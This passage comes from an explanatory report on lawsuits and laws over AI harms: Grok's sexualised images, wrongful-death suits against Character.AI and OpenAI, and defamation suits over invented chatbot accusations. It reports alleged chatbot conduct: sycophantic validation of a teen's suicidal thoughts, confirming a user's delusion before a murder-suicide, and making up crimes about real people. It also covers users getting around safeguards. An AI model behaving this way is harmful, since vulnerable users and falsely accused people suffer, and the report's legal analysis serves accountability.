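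One way around the problem is to sue over what the company itself said. Oregon and Virginia did so on November 23, 2026, alleging that the companies behind Grok misled consumers about its safeguards. Section 230 is a weaker defence here because that claim does not depend on who made the images. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards is itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). This second claim is closer to the disputed question because it concerns the product.

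Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, alleges that the companies considered the missing safeguards "a feature, not a bug" and advertised them as a "spicy mode". The company says it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. By its lawyers' own dates, the company added the first new filter six days after the launch and the last of the January limits 22 days after it. Both states' cases are undecided.

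### Minnesota's ban on the tools

Minnesota bans apps and websites that let users generate sexualised images of people without their consent. Lawmakers passed the ban 197 to 1, the governor signed it on May 7, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that the companies behind such services face fines of $500,000 for each violation. The people in the images can also sue the company that offers the tool, which they cannot do under the Take It Down Act.

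The fine is more than nine times the maximum penalty for ignoring a removal request under the federal act, and it has no total cap. If each image counts as a separate violation, 100 images would cost a company $50 million, more than all three caps in the Amsterdam order combined. But the fine goes to the state, so the right to sue is probably worth more to someone like Ruth.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and asked for a temporary restraining order two days later. The court refused it on July 31 and refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes two of the judge's reasons. The state had a strong interest in preventing a harm that xAI did not dispute. And xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed, which "strongly suggests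 a lack of irreparable harm". These reasons concern whether to suspend the law while the case goes on. They do not settle whether it is constitutional.

xAI's main objection is that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Pictures are a form of speech, and American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. A ban on a tool also applies before anyone has published anything, so it could stop pictures that nobody would ever see, along with satire or art that the law was never meant to reach. A developer facing $500,000 fines has every reason to refuse doubtful requests, just as a platform facing the federal penalty has reason to remove doubtful posts.

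Minnesota argues that photorealistic sexual images of real people, made without their consent, cause serious harm and have little value as speech. But the state laws that courts have already upheld punish the person who shares a picture, so Minnesota will have to persuade the court that the same reasoning covers the company whose software makes one. Its best argument may be that someone can generate and post a picture in a minute, so punishing the poster comes too late to protect the victim.

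The law remains in force during the lawsuit. Minnesota does not seem to have fined anyone yet, and there is no clear evidence that xAI changed Grok for users there.

### The European ban

The EU has had its own ban since December 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, for which the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

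The ban applies to developers when a system's purpose is to make intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bars a company from putting a general tool such as Grok on the market if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. Examples of these measures in the regulation's introductory text, which guides how courts read it, include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and acting on reports of misuse. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such images, not if they produce one by accident.

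Under the Amsterdam court's order, xAI owes the penalty if Grok undresses a Dutch resident without consent, however good its filters are. The EU ban allows a company with state-of-the-art safeguards an occasional failure, provided that it corrects the problem. Outsiders can test compliance with the Dutch order more easily, as Offlimits showed with one photograph. Deciding whether safeguards are "adequate" under the EU ban will take experts and probably years of argument.

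The EU ban also covers fewer kinds of images than the Dutch order, which applies to undressing someone "partially or wholly". The ban covers realistic depictions of genitals, buttocks, breasts and sexual acts, but not partly nude pictures that do not reveal these. Many of the January complaints concerned pictures in which Grok had put women into bikinis, which the ban would generally not cover. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 3 million images is therefore a poor guide to how many the ban would have stopped.

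The ban offers some help against people who run open models on their own computers. The developer of an open model must also take reasonable measures, judged by how it releases the model, and must expect users to try to get around them. It does not have to anticipate significant technical modification, so a determined user with some skill could still remove the safeguards. That user would then be the one breaking the law, but an authority would have to find them to enforce it.

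### The open EU investigation

Europe already had a law that might have prevented the January images. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok on January 26, 2026. More than ten months later, it had not reached a decision.

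Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or closely related to it. She also asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only the will to enforce its existing rules.

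The two laws probably serve different purposes. The duty to assess risks applies only to very large services, so it does not cover a small nudify site, but the new ban does. For Grok, though, Vergnolle argues persuasively that the Commission could have asked for a risk assessment before X launched the feature. A single credible assessment might have helped the victims more than any of the later remedies.

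An earlier case suggests what a decision might achieve. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the act, partly because X's blue checkmarks misled users. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, but it also proposed changes to end the violations. The Commission accepted them in July 2026, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. Reaching this agreement took about two years of investigation and another seven months after the fine.

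The next decision may be harder to enforce because the US government has taken X's side. On September 24, 2026, the Justice Department said it had applied to support X's challenge in the General Court. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens and was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Vergnolle fears that the same pressure could weaken the Grok investigation. If the Commission does fine X over Grok, the money will go to the EU's budget, and the people in the pictures will still have to bring their own claims.

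## Lawsuits over deaths linked to Character.AI and ChatGPT

Parents who sue a chatbot company after a child's death must show that months of private conversation with its chatbot helped cause the death. Their task is harder than that of Offlimits, which needed one photograph to show a Dutch judge what Grok could do. No jury has yet decided one of these parents' lawsuits. In the oldest, the companies settled on secret terms after a judge let most of the claims go ahead.

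### Sewell Setzer and the ruling of May 2025

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had sexualised conversations with one modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, her two main claims were that the company was negligent towards its young users and that it was strictly liable. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless.

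Garcia also sued Google. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots there and left in 2021 after Google refused to release one. In August 2024, Google rehired both men and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Suing Google mattered because a start-up may not have enough money to compensate many families, and Google does.

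The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, declining at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also accepted that the app could count as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

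The distinction between a chatbot's design and its words has shaped most of the later cases. American courts rarely hold a publisher liable for the ideas in a book, and chatbots cause harm through words. A plaintiff can instead challenge the app's design, such as its lack of a reliable age check or its use of characters that claimed to be human.

### What a secret settlement gives and withholds

On January 7, 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and four others, brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Florida court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Nolan found no admission of liability and no details of the terms in the filings.

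The families presumably received money, though nobody outside the agreement knows how much. They also avoided years of appeals over free speech, which they could have lost, and a trial that would have been painful for parents who had lost a child. In a Los Angeles case that March, a young woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression, and the companies' lawyers used her medical records to point the jury towards abuse at home (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

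Other families lost more from the settlement. No appeals court will now review Judge Conway's ruling, so other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. The public will probably not learn what Character.AI's staff knew about the risks to children, which a trial would have revealed. Other developers can see from the settlement that the chance of having to pay is well above zero, but the amount is undisclosed, so they cannot calculate whether harm would still be profitable.

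The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, which brought Garcia's case, also represent many of the people suing OpenAI. Their lawyers know how much Character.AI and Google paid and can negotiate with that in mind, even if they cannot disclose the amount.

The settlement did not bind the states either. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI one day later.

### Why Character.AI closed its chats to teenagers

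The company made its largest product change ten weeks before the settlement. The table sets its announced changes beside what was happening around it.

| Date | Pressure on Character.AI | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Pop-ups that direct users to a suicide helpline, and a reminder after an hour in the app |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | A separate, more restricted model for under-18s |
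| March 2025 | Motion to dismiss Garcia's case pending | Weekly activity reports for parents |
| September 2025 | Three more families sue, the FTC opens an inquiry into seven chatbot companies, and Garcia testifies in the Senate | No major change |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors | On October 29, an end to open-ended chat for under-18s, by November 25 |
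| January 2026 | Settlement | No major change |

The early changes were modest and came within days of a lawsuit. The ban on open-ended chat, however, cut a group of loyal users off from the app's main function, and it came one day after the senators' bill. In announcing the ban, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits.

That explanation is weak evidence, since a company being sued has good reason not to say that a lawsuit exposed a problem. But it may be partly true. The lawsuits had been running for a year without leading to a ban, and the company decided on one only once Congress, the FTC and California were all involved.

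Garcia's suit also helped to create the other pressures. It gave reporters a story backed by documents and led to her Senate testimony, and she campaigned for the California law. Litigation was probably the main cause of the ban, but mostly through the attention it brought rather than any court order. The settlement cannot have caused the ban. If anything, the ban may have made settling easier, because the company could pay the existing families with less fear that many new ones would sue.

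Lawyers for the families told Nolan's magazine, Fortune, that they worried about how the company would enforce the ban and how suddenly losing a character would affect teenagers who had come to depend on it.

### The claims against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26 of that year for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says that the model he used, GPT-4o, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The family also alleges that OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm, as it already did with requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*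 (2025)).

In their complaint, the Raines seek money and an injunction that would require age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter the user (Fortune, 2025). Their lawyers' petition (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026) lists features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and a tendency to keep the user talking.

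On February 3, 2026, a judge assigned twelve of the cases to a single judge in San Francisco. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and would get its own damages, but shared questions, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over, can be decided once. OpenAI supported the arrangement. The Raines opposed it, probably because they had filed more than two months before the next group of families and the order paused every case until the new judge took over. More than 15 months after they sued, the Raines have not had a trial.

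By December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias into dark philosophical conversations and that, when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are recovering from what Tech Justice Law (2026) calls AI-induced psychosis.

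Other suits concern people killed by chatbot users. Stein-Erik Soelberg murdered his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates are suing, his in federal court, where the judge refused to wait for the state cases (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Families from Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where a user carried out a school shooting, allege that OpenAI's public relations officials overruled its safety team, which had wanted to report the shooter's account to the police. OpenAI disputes this (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026), but it has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly a week before the first of those suits.

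No jury has decided any of these cases. A Georgia judge ruled on a defamation claim against OpenAI in 2025, but defamation claims raise quite different questions from claims over a death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) described families who still did not know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### Misuse and causation

Among its defences, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would take it outside product liability law. If that argument succeeds, the families would have to prove negligence, which requires showing what a careful company would have done differently.

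OpenAI also blames misuse. In its formal answer to the Raines in November 2025, it said that Adam had broken its terms, which require parental consent for minors and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and that he had got around its safeguards. Misuse is usually a strong defence only when the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. It is hard to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen a teenager in crisis talking to ChatGPT about suicide, since the company revealed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users did so each week.

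Causation is the better defence. OpenAI says that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The World Health Organization's estimates also imply that about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. So the deaths of some users, even after they talked to ChatGPT about suicide, prove very little about the cause.

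The families therefore depend on the transcripts, which are unusually good evidence because a jury can read what the user said, what ChatGPT replied, and how the conversation changed over months. Most suicide cases have no such record. The legal test also helps the families. The Los Angeles jury only had to find that the young woman's use of social media was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that it created them. A jury that believed Adam Raine was already at risk could still find that ChatGPT made his death more likely.

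Holding the company liable is harder when a user harms someone else. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may have a stronger case because they allege that OpenAI's staff had seen the danger.

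### Should liability be strict?

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that strict liability for AI reflects "an epistemological arrogance". As JURIST reports, he thinks courts would see the victims and miss the much larger number of people whom the systems help. A company that had to pay for every harm, and received no credit for the benefits, might withhold a product that makes society better off. This is a serious point about chatbots, because some of those 1.2 million people a week may have nobody else to talk to, and ChatGPT may have persuaded some of them to call a helpline.

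One argument for strict liability is that parents would not have to prove the company was careless. To prove negligence, a parent has to reconstruct what OpenAI's engineers knew and which tests they skipped, using documents the company holds. Strict liability also makes developers consider how widely to offer a product, not just how carefully to build it. Even a company that takes every reasonable precaution with a companion chatbot might do better to keep 14-year-olds off it if it has to pay for the harm.

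The two sides are closer than they seem, because strict product liability does not make a company pay for every injury. The plaintiff still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Under one of California's tests for a defective design, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company can avoid liability by proving that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That lets OpenAI present the evidence McGinnis worries about. The two sides disagree over who should lose when nobody can measure the benefits. The California test puts that burden on the company, which seems the better place for it because OpenAI has the data and could run the studies.

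### What OpenAI changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about how it planned to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in crisis. It launched parental controls about five weeks later, on September 29, 2025. In October it said that an updated model had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. In January 2026 it began rolling out software that estimates whether a user is under 18, and in February it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

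Given the timing of the post, the lawsuit very likely at least sped up the first changes. The FTC inquiry, which included OpenAI, started two weeks later, so the later changes have more than one possible cause. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and OpenAI might have retired it anyway.

These measures overlap with what the Raines asked for, including the parental controls and a form of age check. The main omission is the independent monitor. OpenAI reports its own results, chooses its own measures, and can reverse any of these changes without asking a court.

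OpenAI also takes a legal risk by making its product safer, because California's courts let plaintiffs in strict liability cases use a later safety fix as evidence that the earlier product was defective. American federal courts generally do not, so that companies will not be afraid to make fixes. California's supreme court reasoned in 1974 that a mass producer would not risk more injuries and lawsuits just to keep such evidence from a jury. OpenAI has so far acted consistently with that reasoning by continuing to improve its product.

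### The attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

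The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about how the company tests autonomous agents, which are AI systems that act on their own.

A state that sues over a false safety claim has to show that the company misled consumers, but it does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. Any civil penalties would go to the state, so families would benefit mainly if the state won an order that changed the product or made documents public that they could use.

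### What the cases against Meta produced

The closest evidence of what a trial can do comes from a social media case. In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury awarded the young woman known as KGM $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta must pay 70 percent and Google the rest, though both said they would appeal. The punitive award is far below the rough limit of ten times compensation, and is a small fraction of the one a Florida jury imposed on Tesla over its Autopilot system.

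Meta has lately made about $60 billion a year in profit, so it earns its $4.2 million share of the award in about 37 minutes. One juror told reporters, "We wanted them to feel it," but it is hard to believe that Meta did. The case was a test for about 2,000 others. If all of them ended in the same award with the same split, Meta would owe $8.4 billion, or about seven weeks of profit. The verdict's main effect was to provide a figure for valuing the pending claims, which the Character.AI settlement did not do.

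Companies can also avoid a damages verdict by settling test cases. Snap and TikTok settled with KGM before her trial. In May, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first school district case due for trial in federal court, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026).

State enforcement produced far more. A federal trial of claims by four states began in Oakland in August 2026, and the states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta settled in less than ten days. It agreed to court-enforceable limits on teen social media use and to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, plus over $1 billion to Texas (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Meta denies wrongdoing, and at the end of August the main deal still needed a judge's approval (Fortune, 2026).

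For users under 18, Meta agreed to limit use to two hours a day, require breaks from scrolling, hide like counts, block overnight use and strengthen age checks. An independent auditor will oversee compliance, and part of the money will pay for youth mental health programmes (eMarketer's *Meta settlement raises the bar for teen mental health safeguards*). KGM's $6 million came with no such requirements.

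The sum is still small for Meta, which will pay $12 billion over ten years, or about 2 percent of its current profit each year. It will pay another $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap settle on similar terms (OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026)). This odd condition makes sense for both sides, because if only Instagram closes at night, teenagers can move to TikTok, which would hurt Meta and do little for their sleep. Meta may well gain from paying more to have its rivals bound by the same rules. A court order against one chatbot company would have the same weakness as a settlement with Meta alone, because a teenager who cannot talk to a character on one app can usually find another.

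There is reason to doubt that the limits will work. Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) quotes a scholar who expects determined teenagers to find ways around them. Yaël Eisenstat told PBS it was too early to tell what the settlement would change. Her research group recently audited dozens of safety tools at Meta and other companies and found that most fell short. Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn’t* adds that Meta avoided a drastic redesign and pushed much of the work onto parents.

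### Which orders change a product

If a chatbot case reaches a remedy, the lawyers will probably consult the review of past remedies by Chapman and colleagues. They come from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the University of Southern California's Neely Center and Tech Justice Law, which is counsel in many of the cases above, including the Raines'. They read old orders and settlements, interviewed lawyers, and discussed a draft with more than 60 specialists over two days. Many of those specialists work for plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so the review is best read as informed advice from one side of these disputes. But its view that money alone rarely changes conduct fits what happened with Meta.

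The team's most important recommendation for chatbots is to ban the specific features that caused the harm or, where a ban would go too far, to turn them off by default. Minors should get a version that does not imitate a human. Courts could also limit what a chatbot remembers between conversations. Tools that users or parents must find and switch on, such as OpenAI's parental controls, are much weaker because few people use them.

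Several other proposals concern what goes on inside the company:

- **Pay.** Bonuses should not depend on the behaviour that caused the harm. Opioid makers had to stop paying staff according to sales volume, and a chatbot company could have to stop rewarding teams for time spent in conversation.
- **Experiments.** The company should exempt a group of users from design changes for at least a year and compare them with everyone else. This could show whether a change harms people, which no individual lawsuit can.
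- **Documents.** The company should pay for a public archive of its internal papers, as tobacco companies had to do in the 1990s. Researchers have since based hundreds of publications on those papers.

Chapman and colleagues left out orders that rely on users' consent, because people stop reading consent requests. They also warn that a compliance officer or committee can become a formality unless the order also changes the product.

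Private plaintiffs may struggle to win some of these terms. The team thinks attorneys general and regulators are better placed to run long-term measurement because it needs years of supervision. A family can ask for a public archive, but a defendant will usually pay extra to avoid one, and a family with funeral and therapy bills may reasonably take the money.

### California's companion chatbot law

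California has tried to make it easier to sue with its companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but not customer service bots. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if users might reasonably think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and referring users in crisis to help. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them.

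Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum would mean little to the Raines, but it could matter a great deal to people with smaller injuries, who would otherwise find a lawsuit too expensive. If 50,000 teenagers could show that a company's failure to send the reminders had harmed them, the company would owe at least $50 million. But they would have to prove that the failure caused the harm, and causation is the hardest thing to prove in these cases.

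California's companion chatbot law requires less than some companies now do voluntarily. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and the same day vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred minors from many companion chatbots. Character.AI announced its own ban 16 days later. An operator might comply with the law while letting a 14-year-old talk to a romantic character all night, with a reminder every three hours.

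No court seems to have ruled on a claim under the California law yet. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine died before it took effect, so it does not apply to their deaths. Mathias Habib died after it took effect, but he lived in Lebanon, so his family would first have to persuade a judge that the law protects a child living abroad from a company based in San Francisco.

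## False statements by chatbots and the suits over them

The parents suing Character.AI and OpenAI challenge a chatbot's design to avoid suing over its words. Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime cannot avoid this, because the words themselves cause the harm. The obvious claim is defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. But as of early December 2026, no court appears to have awarded damages against an AI developer for defamation. In Taiwan, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026) checked five disputes in mid-November and found no award in any of them.

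### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent at Ruth's school that Ruth was convicted of theft. To win damages in an American court, she would have to show that this was a false statement of fact about her, rather than an opinion or an obvious fiction. She would also have to show that someone else received it in circumstances where a reasonable reader could believe it, and that the company was at fault. She would usually have to show some harm too, although many states presume harm from an accusation as serious as a crime.

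Proving that someone else received the statement is harder when a chatbot made it. A newspaper prints the same sentence for every reader, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user in private. Ruth might well learn of the accusation by asking the chatbot about herself, and a statement that only she has read cannot support a defamation claim. The company's records may show who else received it, but she can demand them only if her case reaches discovery.

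For a private person such as Ruth, fault normally means negligence. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Judge Meghan Adams explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) that the proof must be clear and convincing and must concern the particular people responsible for the publication. Nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so it is hard to say whose knowledge matters.

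### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought the first of these cases to reach a ruling on its merits. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money as its chief financial officer. He had never held that job, and the suit contained no such accusation.

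On May 19, 2025, Georgia judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Law professor Eric Goldman reviews her reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

She held that ChatGPT's answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen its warnings. The training data for the version he used ended before the date of the lawsuit he was asking about. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

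Walters also failed to prove negligence, because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would be liable however careful it was. The US Supreme Court has barred defamation liability without fault since 1974, at least on matters of public concern, so plaintiffs cannot use the strict liability claim that the parents bring against OpenAI.

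Cason treated Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not call anyone to contradict this. Goldman sees a problem with judging OpenAI by its industry's standard, because OpenAI is the largest company and more or less sets that standard.

Finally, Walters admitted that he had lost nothing, which ruled out both actual and presumed damages. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) counts the lack of defamatory meaning, fault and damages as three independent grounds for the ruling against Walters, so he would have had to overcome all three.

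### Plaintiffs with better facts

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much about stronger ones, and the suits against Google are stronger in different ways.

| Plaintiff | Who received the statement | Fault to prove | Harm claimed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | One journalist, who did not believe it | Actual malice | None | OpenAI won |
| Robby Starbuck, activist | Two people who raised it with him, and possibly many more | Actual malice | Emotional distress | Judge refused to dismiss the case |
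| James Keene, author | People named in his complaint | Actual malice | Damage to reputation | Part of the case survived |
| Wolf River Electric, solar company | Customers who cancelled | Probably negligence | Lost contracts | Back in state court |

Starbuck, a conservative activist, first sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had said he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. They settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and invented answers. Neither side disclosed any payment. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether his advice improved the chatbot. Meta would be unlikely to offer Ruth a similar role.

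Starbuck's suit against Google, filed in October 2025, lists 22 false statements, including accusations of rape and a conviction for assault. Judge Adams refused to dismiss it on July 24, 2026, but did not decide whether Google is liable. Google had relied on the Walters decision, but she noted that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true at this stage. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. Google did not raise Section 230.

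Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the AI's own answers. He alleges that Google's AI generated answers stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that he could not claim the AI habitually gives false answers and then rely on these ones. Adams called the theory "sensational" but said it was possible, which is all that Delaware requires at this stage. A chatbot ordinarily has no access to records of what it has told other users, so these answers are probably made up too.

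Starbuck's letters are better evidence. Google's legal department received them on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If they identified the same falsehoods, Google had a warning that OpenAI never received from Walters. A complaint therefore strengthens a later lawsuit, which gives developers more reason to correct errors about people who complain than to prevent errors about everyone else.

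Wolf River, based in Minnesota, has the clearest losses. It alleges that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, said the state attorney general was suing it over its sales practices. No such suit existed. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had cancelled after reading about the supposed suit on Google. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) identifies one lost contract worth $150,000 and describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, partly because Wolf River does not seem to be a public figure.

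The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, equal to about 165 contracts of that size, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It will struggle to prove all of that, because its sales staff noticed the cancellations only late in 2024 and courts normally compensate a business for lost profit, not the full price of a contract. But it needs to prove only one cancelled contract to show real harm, and Walters could not show any.

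Google transferred Wolf River's case to federal court too late, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts without considering the merits. 報新聞 found no further ruling by November 15, about 20 months after Wolf River sued.

### Do warnings protect the developer?

Google's broadest defence is that its products warn users about mistakes. In a January 2026 brief to a federal court in Illinois, it argued that ordinary users don't read AI Overviews as fact because of these warnings, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). If courts accept this argument, nearly every case would fail, because a developer can put the same warning under every answer.

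The argument fits poorly with the way companies sell these products. In a case about a German publisher, the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), observed that an AI Overview would be much less useful if users had to check every linked source themselves. It held that a person who makes a statement is not excused because others could disprove it by further research. A warning probably matters when a reader has specific reasons for doubt, as Riehl did, and matters much less when a homeowner looks up a solar company and finds a confidently worded summary with links.

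### Why correction is difficult

Ruth would probably care more about a correction than about money. A publisher can correct a web page by deleting the false sentence. A language model usually has no stored sentence to delete. It produces an answer one word at a time from billions of numerical settings, which also shape its other answers, and it may answer the same question differently tomorrow. Further training may make the false statement less likely.

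Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews repeated a falsehood about him after he had complained about it. He says he first complained in May 2025, after AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that, according to his new complaint, an Overview again said he was serving a life sentence in June 2026, and another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" that September. He has not yet proved any of this.

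A developer can instead block a name, using software that cuts off the chatbot's answer when a listed name appears. Late in 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write certain names. One name was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said he was convicted in a bribery scandal that he had reported. Hood threatened to sue in 2023 but gave up, mainly because of the cost. 報新聞 reports that OpenAI corrected what newer versions of ChatGPT said about him, while the older version showed an error message.

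A name filter is quick to add, but it blocks true information along with false, so a user could not learn that Hood was the whistleblower. It also affects everyone who shares the name. A user may get around it by misspelling the name or asking about "the mayor in the bribery scandal". The filter does not change the underlying model, so another product built on the same model may repeat the accusation. Corrections such as Hood's are better because they give the reader the truth, but the developer has to make them one person at a time.

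American courts seldom order such corrections. They have traditionally been reluctant to forbid someone from repeating a libel, particularly before a final judgment, because doing so comes close to censorship.

### The German orders

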